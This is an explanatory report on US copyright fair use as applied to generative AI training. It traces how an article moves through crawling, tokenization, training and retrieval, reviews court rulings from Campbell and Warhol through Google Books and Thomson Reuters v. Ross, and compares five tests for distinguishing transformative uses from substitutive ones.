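# Distinguishing model uses that transform training data from uses that substitute for it

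## What happens to a work inside an AI system, and the five tests compared here

To build chatbots, image generators and other generative AI systems, developers copy very large quantities of books, news articles, photographs, songs and computer code. Much of this material is under copyright, the legal right that lets authors control the copying of their works. In the United States, copying a work without permission may still be legal if it counts as fair use, a defence that judges developed case by case and Congress wrote into statute in 1976. Arguments about fair use are often about whether the copying is transformative, meaning that it puts the work to a further purpose, or substitutes for the original, so that people have less reason to buy, visit or license it.

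Bruni's *Training on Trial* put the number of active US copyright lawsuits over generative AI at nearly one hundred in March 2026. Most of them attack the copying of works for training, and several also attack what the systems produce. Judges decide such cases by weighing circumstances against each other. Engineers and economists can measure some of those circumstances, such as how much of a book a model can reproduce or how many readers a news site loses. It is an open question whether any such measurement can distinguish transforming a work from replacing it.

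### One article, stage by stage

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes a 900-word article online about a bridge with a dangerous vibration. The article begins, "The bridge had been humming for weeks before anyone measured it." The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), a study of generative AI training, describes what can happen to such an article next.

The first stage is acquisition. A crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, downloads a complete copy of the article. The crawler may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, whose free archive holds more than 250 billion pages. Scraped collections like that one made up 82 percent of the weighted training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone can download the copy in Common Crawl, but only employees can open one saved by a company's own crawler. Other works are licensed, and some are pirated.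 One collection, Books3, holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

Next the developer builds a dataset. Software filters out poor-quality pages and removes clutter such as "next" buttons and like counts from the rest. It sometimes removes the author's name and the copyright notice too. Developers may sample favoured sources more than once, so the dataset can hold several full copies of the same document. Staff can read all of these copies, and so can the public if the developer releases the dataset. Many large developers keep their datasets for later models.

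A program then converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks; 900 English words become roughly 1,200 tokens. Nobody reads an article in this form, but the same program can turn the tokens back into the text, so the token file is still a copy on the developer's machines.

Training comes after that. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. Given a run of tokens, the function returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For an article with tokens x₁ to x_T and a model with weights θ, the quantity to reduce is

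L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed from t = 2 to T,

and each step changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is a small step size. Say that after "The bridge had been" the model gives "humming" a probability of one in a thousand, because "closed" and "built" are far more usual. That word then adds 6.9 to the sum (the natural logarithm of 0.001, with the sign reversed). One step might raise the probability slightly and bring the figure down to 6.8. The developer repeats this for every token and across vast numbers of other passages, all of which shift the same weights.

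Copies exist throughout training. Engineers load the whole dataset onto fast storage, and the machines hold each batch of text in memory while they process it. Nobody outside the company sees these working copies, and they may last only a very short time. The U.S. Copyright Office says they can still last long enough to count legally as copies, depending on the hardware and software.

Whether the finished weights contain a copy is disputed. Google told the Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model, and OpenAI described weights as "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set contains around 80,000 gigabytes of images. Weights that small can't store everything, but they could store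 some of it. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whose work the Office discusses, point out that the patterns in a model can range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that the most specific patterns are the training text itself. When researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's famous nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent after "Colorless" and gave each later word more than 90 percent. If the bridge article had appeared in the training data often enough, a model might give the article's opening words similarly high probabilities. This is memorisation, the encoding of particular training text or images in the weights so that someone can get them out again.

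People can't read an article by looking at a model's weights. They learn what the weights contain by running the model, and developers differ in who they let do that and how freely. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models on servers and sell access. Meta, Microsoft and Google have released models that anyone can download, and one version of Llama 3 was downloaded more than six million times in the month before the Copyright Office checked.

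Finally, a user types a question about the bridge. Without retrieval, the system works from the weights alone: it picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The user sees the newspaper's wording only if the chosen tokens happen to reproduce it and no filter blocks the answer. With retrieval, the system fetches documents when the question is asked, from a search engine or a database the developer has already filled, and adds their text to the model's input. The system then certainly has a copy of the article, even if the article was never in the training data. The user usually sees a summary or a few quoted lines with a link, but publishers suing the AI company Cohere allege that a panel in its developer interface displayed retrieved articles in full.

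### Expression, ideas and the four factors

Copyright protects the newspaper's expression, meaning its particular wording, imagery or arrangement, and leaves facts, ideas and style free for anyone to use. A rival paper or a chatbot may report the fact that a bridge vibrated for weeks, but the article's sentences and the way the reporter put them together are expression. A chatbot answer that gives the facts in new words may therefore take nothing that copyright covers, even if the user never opens the newspaper's site.

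The crawler, however, took the whole article, expression included. Unless the developer has a licence, it needs a defence, and in the United States that is fair use. Congress told judges to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works getting stronger protection than factual ones;
3. the amount and importance of the part used, relative to the whole work;
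4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh all four factors together, without a formula, in light of copyright's aim of encouraging the creation and spread of knowledge and art. The party claiming fair use has to prove it.

### How "transformative" got its meaning

The word "transformative" does not appear among the fair use factors. The idea dates to 1841, when Justice Joseph Story wrote that a court should consider, among other things, whether a use would "supersede the objects" of the original work. Pierre Leval, then a federal trial judge, supplied the modern term in *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (1990), which he wrote after an appeals court had disagreed with two of his fair use decisions. He argued that courts had been ruling on intuition, and proposed that the first factor should depend mainly on whether the use is transformative. A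 transformative use would employ the quoted matter in a different manner or for a different purpose, as raw material for new information or insight, rather than repackage the original.

Leval also admitted a mistake in his ruling for a biographer of J. D. Salinger. He had based it on the biography being instructive as a whole, but he now thought the biographer had quoted some passages from Salinger's letters only because they made good reading. He concluded that judges must examine each quotation separately, since a useful book can contain unjustified ones.

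The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the proposal in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and released the parody anyway. An appeals court held that its commercial purpose ruled out fair use, but the justices unanimously reversed. They held that a new work is transformative if it adds something with a further purpose or different character, and that the more transformative it is, the less its commercial nature and similar considerations count against it. They reasoned that a parodist has to imitate the target to make the point, while a satirist who borrows a song to mock something else needs a separate reason for borrowing. The case still went back to the lower courts, partly because nobody had offered evidence on whether the parody hurt the market for an ordinary, non-parody rap version.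 According to Lunney (2025), a transformative use under this test weighs "perhaps decisively" for fair use under the first factor.

For three decades it was uncertain how much novelty was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter limit in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist work once from her portrait of the musician Prince. The artist, Andy Warhol, made fifteen further works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

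The foundation argued that Warhol had given the picture a new meaning, but the majority held that a new meaning is relevant but not enough. Film adaptations and translations also add new expression, and Congress gave the right to make those to the original author. Transformation is a matter of degree, and here both pictures served the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince. According to an analysis on SCOTUSblog, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion linked the first factor to "the problem of substitution", which is less prominent in Leval's language of insight and new aesthetics.

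The justices also confined their ruling to the 2016 licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been free to make or sell the pictures. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The U.S. Copyright Office applies that rule to AI and says the different uses in a system's development and deployment need separate consideration. Under that approach, a developer could win on training and lose on retrieval, even if both involved the same article.

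### Measuring substitution

Economists have a number for how far one product replaces another, the diversion ratio. In merger cases it is the share of customers leaving one product who turn to a particular rival. For copyright the useful version runs from the new product to the original: if the new product vanished, what share of its users would buy the original instead? With N users, of whom B would otherwise have bought the original,

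D = B / N,

and the original loses D × N sales. Nearly a quarter of a million copies of 2 Live Crew's recording had sold before the publisher sued. If one buyer in a hundred would otherwise have bought Orbison's, the loss was about 2,500 sales; if no buyer would have, it was zero, however well the parody sold. For a free news site, B counts visits that did not happen, and for a photographer it counts licences.

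To fit copyright law, the ratio should be corrected so that B includes only people who got from the new product what they would have gone to the original for. In *Campbell*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a work that takes over demand for the original from one that destroys it. A harsh review may persuade thousands of people not to buy a novel, but copyright gives the novelist no remedy for the lost sales.

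In the past, a use with a truly different purpose tended to serve a different market, so it was less likely to substitute for the original. Bruni argues that this no longer holds for AI training, which may be transformative even though the model's output may still compete with the works it was trained on. Judges need a way to distinguish transformative uses from substitutive ones, and five candidate tests recur in court opinions and technical research. The names used for them here are this report's own.

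- The expression test classes a use as substitution if the work's protected expression reaches the user. A chatbot that prints the whole bridge article on request fails it. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, finds a similar principle in two decades of rulings on technologies that copy works, Google's book-scanning case among them, and in two 2025 decisions that favoured AI developers on training.
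- The purpose test classes a use as substitution if it serves the same purpose as the original. A plagiarism checker passes easily: it copies articles to detect copying, and nobody opens it to find out about bridges.
- The recovery test measures how much of the work someone can get back out of the system. One image generator, prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", returned a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data, so for that picture the answer is almost everything.
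- The counterfactual test compares the output with what the system would have produced if the developer had left the work out of the training data. A chatbot that multiplies seven by eight will answer 56 with or without the bridge article.
- The demand test classes a use as substitution to the extent that it costs the original sales, readers or licences. An app that reposts each morning's newspaper, free, to people who would otherwise subscribe is the plainest case.

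## Scanning books to make them searchable

A search engine for books has to copy the full text of every book it covers, so judges were ruling on wholesale digital copying long before the lawsuits over generative AI. In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of major research libraries and let each library download digital copies of its own volumes. In 2008 a group of universities created HathiTrust, a shared repository for such copies. By the time authors sued, HathiTrust had about eighty member colleges, universities and other nonprofit institutions and held more than ten million works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*.

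In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that letting the public search a collection of scanned library books was fair use. For a book in copyright, the search returned only the numbers of the pages where a word appeared and how often it appeared on each, unless the copyright owner had agreed to show more. The court reasoned that a list of page numbers differs in purpose, expression and meaning from the pages it points to. The libraries had to copy whole books because an index made from parts of them would miss words.

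The same judges let member libraries give the complete text to patrons who cannot read print, such as blind readers. They did not consider this use transformative, because these patrons wanted the books for the same reason as everyone else. But publishers sold few editions that these patrons could use, so the libraries' copies replaced few sales.

In principle, a persistent enough user could also have extracted text from HathiTrust's search, which accepted phrases as well as single words. Someone who knew how a page began could try every likely next word, keep the one that produced a match, and repeat. With 200 candidate words at each step, a 300-word page might take up to 60,000 searches, so buying the book would be far easier. A recovery test therefore has to measure how much effort extraction takes as well as how much text comes out.

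### Google's snippets

Google's own book search showed text from the books it scanned. The leading decision on it is the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), written by Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced courts to the term "transformative". By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books, mostly non-fiction and mostly out of print. It kept page images, a machine-readable text and an index for each one. A search listed every book containing the term and how many times it appeared in each. A related tool charted how often a phrase appeared in books from different periods, so a historian could see, for example, when writers stopped treating "the United States" as a plural.

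The list and the chart contain no prose from the books, but the short extracts that Google calls snippets do. Leval thought snippets made the search much more useful. A search for books on Einstein's theories might return one that mentions Einstein 39 times, and the reader would need a snippet to learn that Einstein is the author's cat.

Google limits how much of a scanned book its search results show. It divides each page into eight horizontal strips, called snippets, so a 300-page book with 24 lines to the page has 2,400 snippets of three lines each. A search for one word shows at most three snippets, and at most one from any page. Repeating the search shows the same snippets, even from another computer. To see more, the user has to search for a different word, which may bring up some of the same snippets.

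Google also permanently withholds one strip on every page and one whole page in every ten. This removes about 21 percent of the text (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/8), though Leval put it at about 22 percent in his opinion. Google shows no snippets for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because three lines might be all the reader wanted. Authors and publishers can also remove a book from snippet view through an online form.

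The authors' lawyers tried to get around this system by hiring researchers, who spent weeks searching the plaintiffs' own books and piecing the results together. The researchers never recovered more than 16 percent of a book, and most of that text was scattered. In the 300-page example, 16 percent is 384 strips, which would take at least 128 different search terms even if no results overlapped.

The people who ran this early recovery test had every reason to get a high number. A program sending many thousands of queries might still have recovered more than the paid searchers did, though never more than the roughly 78 percent that Google left open. Leval gave the order of the words as much weight as their quantity. He wrote that a search revealing every word of a book in alphabetical order would hardly replace the book, while a continuous block of 16 percent would have raised a very different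 question. Since most books are cheap, few people would work for weeks to collect fragments of one.

Google had copied whole books, which would normally count against it under the third fair use factor, the amount taken. Leval held that in such cases this factor depends mainly on how much text becomes accessible to people who might use it in place of the book. He applied similar reasoning to lost sales, which he accepted would sometimes happen. His example was a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds "1921" in a snippet from a biography, and never buys or borrows the book. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a diversion ratio corrected to fit copyright law would not count that student.

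The Authors Guild (2014) objected that Google, unlike HathiTrust, displayed verbatim text and so let people read key portions of books without buying or borrowing them. It also stressed that the project fed a search business with more than $50 billion a year in revenue. Leval answered that news reporting, reviews and parody are normally commercial too. The Guild also pointed to paid schemes for viewing digitised books, and he replied that those let people read substantial parts of a book, whereas Google supplied information about it. He contrasted snippets, which contain whatever lines happen to surround the search term, with telephone ringtones, which sellers choose because they contain the best-loved bars of a song.

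Leval took the risk of hacking more seriously. He wrote that storing the complete scans in a way that exposed them to theft might have substantially weakened Google's defence. The evidence showed that Google kept them on computers cut off from the public internet, and the authors could not identify any theft. The ruling therefore depends on Google keeping the scans private, and Leval limited it to snippet view as Google then designed it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

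### Thumbnails

A search engine that displayed only one corner of each photograph would not be much use. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, accepted smaller versions of whole pictures as fair use in two cases. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a search engine copied a photographer's full-size pictures to its server, made thumbnails, and then deleted the large copies. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), Google's image search displayed thumbnails of pictures that a publisher of nude photographs sold to subscribers. The Second Circuit later explained that the thumbnails led users to the originals but were too low in resolution to replace them.

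Perfect 10 also sold small pictures for mobile phones, which thumbnails might have replaced. The judges rejected this argument because nobody had shown that Google's users were downloading thumbnails to their phones. The same file can therefore point to one product and substitute for another, and in this case whether it was a substitute depended on evidence of how people used it.

### Clips, excerpts and loans

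TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock, made the closed captions searchable, and charged business clients about $500 a month for the service. A client who searched for a product name got a list of clips, each starting fourteen seconds before the name was spoken and running for up to ten minutes. Clients could watch as many clips as they liked.

In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit majority accepted that letting TVEyes's clients watch clips of up to ten minutes was "somewhat transformative", because it helped them find relevant footage in a large volume of programming. The majority still ruled against TVEyes. News segments are short, so ten minutes probably gave a client everything Fox had broadcast on a subject, unaltered, and clients watched for the same reason as Fox's viewers, to learn the news. Fox did not challenge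 the searchable database on appeal, and the judges told the lower court not to forbid TVEyes from offering it, but they expressly took no position on whether it was fair use.

Lewis Kaplan, a trial judge sitting on the panel, agreed with the result but doubted the "transformative" label. He compared the search function to locating fish in the sea, and the clips to laying those fish, unchanged, on ice for customers. He also noted that internet television services had begun to offer some of the same convenience. If convenience makes a service transformative, the service could lose that status once a licensed competitor is equally convenient.

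The majority's evidence of harm was the licence fee that TVEyes had not paid. That argument can be circular, because everyone who copies without permission has failed to pay a fee, so every unlicensed use would count as harmful. The Second Circuit tries to avoid this by counting only fees for uses that would otherwise infringe, and only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. TVEyes had shown there was a market by finding customers for its service. But lost licence fees still can't settle whether a use is fair, because the judges must already have decided that the owner is entitled to charge for that kind of use.

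Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, came closer to Google's model because it sent customers excerpts with links. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc.*, it searched about 162,000 websites every day and emailed subscribers extracts from articles that matched their keywords. The extracts typically included the opening of the article. In that case, Judge Denise Cote (2013) was willing to assume that internet search engines are transformative but still found that Meltwater's copying was not fair use.

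Her reasoning relied heavily on how customers used the service. The trade publisher Information Today reported that customers clicked through to the full article between 0.5 and 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Google News. Meltwater's marketing also hurt its case. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2013), one employee had recommended telling customers that the reports save time "so you don't have to read the full article".

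Low click-through rates overstate how many readers the excerpts took from the full articles, because a publicist who skims fifty excerpts would not otherwise have read fifty articles. The rates do show that customers usually stopped at the excerpt. The Associated Press also had a more direct measure of harm, because it sold licences for this use. Cote described three deals with Meltwater's competitors, one of which defined a snippet as the headline plus the first 140 characters. AP reporters put the most important facts of a story in its opening lines, so even a short extract from the top can take the most valuable part.

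The nonprofit Internet Archive went further than either company. It scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free, normally lending no more copies at a time than the number of printed copies that it and its partner libraries held. Four publishers sued. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit accepted that the lending was non-commercial but held that it was not fair use. People borrowed the scans to read the books, which is what the publishers sell them for. The Archive offered economists' evidence that its loans had not reduced sales, but the judges were not persuaded and concluded that widespread lending of this kind would harm the publishers' market.

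### How the five tests fare

The table applies four of the tests to these services. The counterfactual test gives the same result for all of them because every output depends on a particular work. Removing a book from HathiTrust would remove its page numbers from the search results, and removing a Fox broadcast from TVEyes would remove its clips. The test therefore cannot separate the lawful services from the unlawful ones.

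| Service and ruling | Expression test: what reached users | Purpose test | Recovery test | Demand test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HathiTrust search: fair | No text | Finding books | Page numbers and word counts | No replacement for reading |
| Google Books snippets: fair | A few lines at a time | Finding books | Under 16%, scattered | Some lost sales, often to people seeking a fact |
| Image-search thumbnails: fair | Whole pictures, reduced | Finding pictures | Everything, at low resolution | No proven loss |
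| TVEyes clips: not fair | Up to ten minutes, unaltered | Judges disagreed | Nearly all that a client wanted | Lost licence fees |
| Meltwater excerpts: not fair | Verbatim extracts | Reading the news | Part of each article | Lost licence fees, few clicks |
| Internet Archive loans: not fair | Whole books | Reading books | Everything | Judges inferred harm |

Under a strict expression test, Google's snippets and the thumbnails would fail along with the clips. The purpose test works better, but judges disagreed about how it applied to TVEyes, whose clients could be described as searching or watching depending on the part of the service considered.

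The percentage taken does not decide these cases either. Information Today put Meltwater's excerpts at 4.5 to 60 percent of an article, so some were a smaller share of the work than the researchers had recovered from Google Books. But Meltwater's customers got each excerpt in one readable piece, usually from the top of the story, with no effort. A recovery test that counts order, importance and effort as well as quantity fits every ruling in the table, but only the demand test explains why libraries may give blind readers complete books.

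### What Google's scanning did to book sales

Most of these judges reasoned about lost sales without measuring them. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023) measured them in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*. They used Google's arrangement with Harvard, which was wary of copyright trouble and let Google scan only books whose copyright had expired, mainly American works published before 1923. Google put those books online in full, so the results concern complete free copies, which expose far more of a book than snippets do.

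Google worked through Harvard's main library between 2005 and 2009, largely shelf by shelf. A Harvard official told the economists that nobody had chosen books by subject, so two similar books might go online years apart because of where they stood in the building. Nagaraj and Reimers collected annual US sales of printed copies from 2003 to 2011 for 9,204 English-language titles, of which Google had scanned 3,267. They then estimated

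Y_it = α + β·PostScanned_it + γ_i + μ_it + ε_it.

Y_it is the logarithm of one plus the sales of book i in year t. PostScanned switches from 0 to 1 once the book is online. γ_i controls for a book's permanent traits, such as its fame, and μ_it controls for that year's changes shared by books from the same part of the library. β is the change in a book's sales after scanning, compared with books that Google had not scanned by then.

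The estimate was 0.0466, which corresponds to a 4.8 percent rise in sales. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 7.5 percent. The chance that a title sold at least one copy in a given year rose by 7.7 percentage points, from a base of about 16 percent.

The gains went mostly to books that few people had heard of. Titles that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in the two years before scanning began gained more than 30 percent, while titles with no sales in those years gained a little under 5 percent. For titles that had sold more than 500 copies, the estimate was a fall of about 12 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 28 percent fall to a small rise. Scanning also seems to have helped an author's other books, including ones that Google never scanned.

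Nagaraj and Reimers explain the pattern with two opposing effects. Full-text search helps people discover a book, but a free copy gives them a reason not to buy it. They expected discovery to matter less at Harvard, where readers already had librarians and a good catalogue. Loans of scanned books there fell by about 5 percent.

The evidence that scanning increased sales overall is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase. A typical title in the sample sold no copies in a typical year, so estimates of the percentage change depend heavily on the statistical method. In a 2019 draft, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works*, Nagaraj and Reimers reported a rise of about 35 percent. One alternative model in the published paper gives nearly the same figure, but with a range from about zero to more than 80 percent. Their other checks all give positive estimates.

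They also estimate that publishers would earn about $3,750 in extra profit on each scanned book, compared with a scanning cost of about $16. The profit estimate is doubtful because it applies the average percentage gain in sales, which mostly reflects obscure titles, to average sales of 5,000 copies, which mostly reflect popular ones. They found no gain for popular titles. About half of the rise in sales came from new editions, nearly all from small publishers, who needed no permission to reprint these books but would need a licence for a book in copyright.

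Nagaraj and Reimers contrast this finding with most studies of music and film piracy, which find a substantial loss of sales, and with an earlier study of paid e-books, which found no effect on print sales. They think the difference is due to search and to the inconvenience of reading a whole book on Google's website. They also expect snippets to help sales more than full text does, because snippets let people search a book without giving them a free copy, but they lacked the data to test this on books in copyright. The nearest evidence is an internal Amazon study that found 9 percent higher sales for books with a similar search-inside feature. Publishers choose which books get that feature, so it may not be the cause of the higher sales.

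The recovery test and the demand test gave opposite results for a few thousand old books. Anyone could read the complete text for free, yet the printed copies sold better.

### Does the Google ruling cover AI training?

In October 2026 that question came before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. His court is bound by Second Circuit decisions, so both sides have reason to argue over what Leval decided. Sag, who filed in support of neither party, argues that the ruling applies directly, as two trial judges in California had concluded about similar copying in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. He says judges should decide whether a use is transformative by looking at what a system outputs under realistic conditions. He accepts, however, that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as harm in appropriate circumstances.

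The Copyright Alliance, an association of copyright owners, says the Google case and the image-search cases are distinguishable. It argues that earlier fair use rulings may be instructive but cannot dictate the result in a new case, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 Warhol decision significantly undermines the rulings OpenAI relies on. It also points to a market for training licences, citing deals such as the Associated Press's 2023 agreement with OpenAI. Sag replies that a licence granting access or settling the threat of a lawsuit does not establish a broader market, and that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet.

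Leval's opinion supports arguments for both OpenAI and copyright owners. OpenAI can cite the phrase-frequency tool, which he treated as part of Google's transformative purpose. The tool turned millions of books into statistics about words, and a language model's weights are partly that as well. But a language model can also write a paragraph, which the tool cannot. Leval also required a justification for copying, and he accepted Google's because it provided information about the books that people could not otherwise get. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story is not asking for information about any of the books in its training data. He dismissed the licensing schemes cited by the authors suing Google because those schemes paid for reading, a different service from Google's. A licence for AI training covers the disputed use itself, although the owners can rely on it only if they had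 a right to charge for that use in the first place.

The Second Circuit based its conclusion about snippets on evidence of what determined searchers had managed to extract. A defence that relies on the ruling needs similar evidence about the model in question. Without it, a court has Leval's principle that copying a whole book can be fair when the public sees very little of it, but no evidence of how much the model reveals.

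## Training a rival search tool and training a general model

Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, trained its search tool on thousands of notes written by a competitor's editors but never showed the notes to its customers. It did better on the expression test than Google Books, but on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, still ruled against it. In June 2025, two trial judges in California had found that training a chatbot on whole books was highly transformative, even though a chatbot can generate text, including stories, and Ross's tool could not. The rulings differ in large part because the judges described the purpose of the copying differently.

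### How a headnote became a training example

American court opinions are free of copyright, but there are millions of them, and lawyers pay for help finding the right one. Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes above the opinions. Each headnote summarises one point of law and links to the passage it summarises. Editors try to keep each one under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but it has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

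Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who had entered an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in ordinary English and get back relevant passages from judicial opinions. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross already had about ten million opinions to search but needed examples to teach a program which passages answer which questions.

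Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to write the memos. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled every passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, and each memo had to include at least one of each. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because the headnotes were, according to one document in the case, "an easy way" to frame them. The passage labelled great was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

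Suppose a headnote read, "A landlord who knows that a stairway is defective and fails to repair it within a reasonable time is liable to a tenant who falls." A memo writer could turn this into a question by moving a few words: "Is a landlord who knows that a stairway is defective and fails to repair it within a reasonable time liable to a tenant who falls?" The memo would label the passage linked to the headnote "great," a passage about a landlord's broken railing perhaps "good," one about repairs in general "topical," and one about pet deposits "irrelevant."

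Ross converted the memos into a form that a machine could read and trained its program on them. In simplified form, such a program gives each passage p a score s(q, p) for a question q, and training adjusts the program until

s(q, great) > s(q, good) > s(q, topical) > s(q, irrelevant)

for as many memos as possible. The program can then score passages for questions nobody wrote a memo about. A lawyer who asked Ross about a collapsed balcony would get quotations from public opinions, ranked by score, with no headnote among them.

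Thomson Reuters had to show that the memo writers had copied its editors' wording rather than simply quoting the opinions. Most of the evidence came from Ross's own expert, who identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording the memo questions closely resembled, while the underlying opinions read quite differently. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, Bibas thought he needed no expert because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

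Ross openly sought Westlaw's customers. It ran advertisements comparing the two services and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms switched. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

### Two descriptions of the same training

In 2023 Bibas had left the main fair use questions to a jury. In February 2025 he reversed himself in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Ross appealed. By then the two sides largely agreed on how the training worked, so they argued over how to characterize it.

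The question on appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, as listed by the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, refers to Ross's "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". On this description, headnotes written as research aids for lawyers gain a new purpose as training material for a machine. Thomson Reuters focused instead on the finished product, a case-law search service that Ross had built using parts of another.

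In the transcript of the Third Circuit's June 2026 oral argument in *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Emil Bove repeatedly asks Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, how the product differs from what happens when Bove logs into Westlaw in the morning. Davies concedes that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same", but says the real difference is inside the system, where Ross had taught a neural network the language of the law.

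Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, considered the use from the customer's point of view. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary by Markus Brinsa (2026), sets out her reasoning factor by factor. She allowed that the training step "arguably" made the use slightly different. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so she found the use "minimally transformative, at best". She distinguished Google's book search because it served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross hoped its users would give up Westlaw.

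The headnotes Ross copied already help people find the law, so a search tool built from them does the same job. If Ross had trained the same program on legal textbooks, it could have argued that people read textbooks to learn the law and use search tools to locate it, much as the HathiTrust judges distinguished reading books from searching them. The program and its answers might still have been almost identical. The purpose test compares a use with a particular work, so a model can share the purpose of some of its training data but not the rest.

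### The remaining factors and the market for training data

Montgomery-Reeves found that the second factor slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the third factor, Ross stressed that it had copied only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, close to the number of memos and about ten times the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling. She was not persuaded by the small percentage, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross had taken more than it needed when it could have used the free opinions.

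The fourth factor, market harm, favored Thomson Reuters. Its lawyer, Dale Cendali, had described three kinds of harm: customers leaving Westlaw for Ross, loss of the exclusive right to train its own products on headnotes, and loss of a potential market in which other companies would pay to train on them. Davies replied that nobody buys headnotes separately, so there was no market to harm. Montgomery-Reeves raised an earlier Third Circuit case in which Disney did not sell its film trailers separately either, but used them to attract people to its website. The court had found harm when another company supplied rival trailers.

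*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on the headnotes, and the court did not think the absence of licences to other companies disproved the market. At oral argument, Davies had objected that this reasoning was circular, because a company could think of a new use, build it, and then hear from the copyright owner that it would have done the same. Bove answered that Thomson Reuters did seem to have been trying things like this. Cendali said the company had trained on headnotes four years before Ross existed, though Davies described that system as an old algorithm that only led from one headnote to another.

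Mills reads the ruling too broadly, taking it to mean that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court had already found that Ross's use was barely transformative and that its product competed directly with Westlaw, and an owner's claim to licence fees is much stronger when the use has the same purpose as the original. A specific market was also easy to describe in Ross's case, because other companies build legal search tools and Ross had paid contractors to get material it could not get from Thomson Reuters.

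It is harder to say how many customers Westlaw lost because of the copying. Both sides agreed that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions. Cendali said Ross's own experts had admitted this, and Davies told the judges that any other 0.08 percent of the headnotes would have worked as well. Had Ross written the questions itself, it might have offered the same service at the same price a little later, and some firms would still have switched. Westlaw would have lost those customers to competition, which copyright doesn't prevent. A strict version of the demand test would count only the customers Ross won because copying got it to market sooner or more cheaply, and nobody seems to have tried to count them.

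The court did not need that number, because Ross had the burden of proving that it had caused no harm. Davies objected that only Thomson Reuters had Westlaw's subscriber figures, and he pointed out that some customers had returned from Ross to Westlaw. Cendali argued that courts must consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and that Thomson Reuters would have less reason to keep paying editors if any rival could train on their work. This argument does not depend on how many customers Ross itself took.

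### Objections to the ruling

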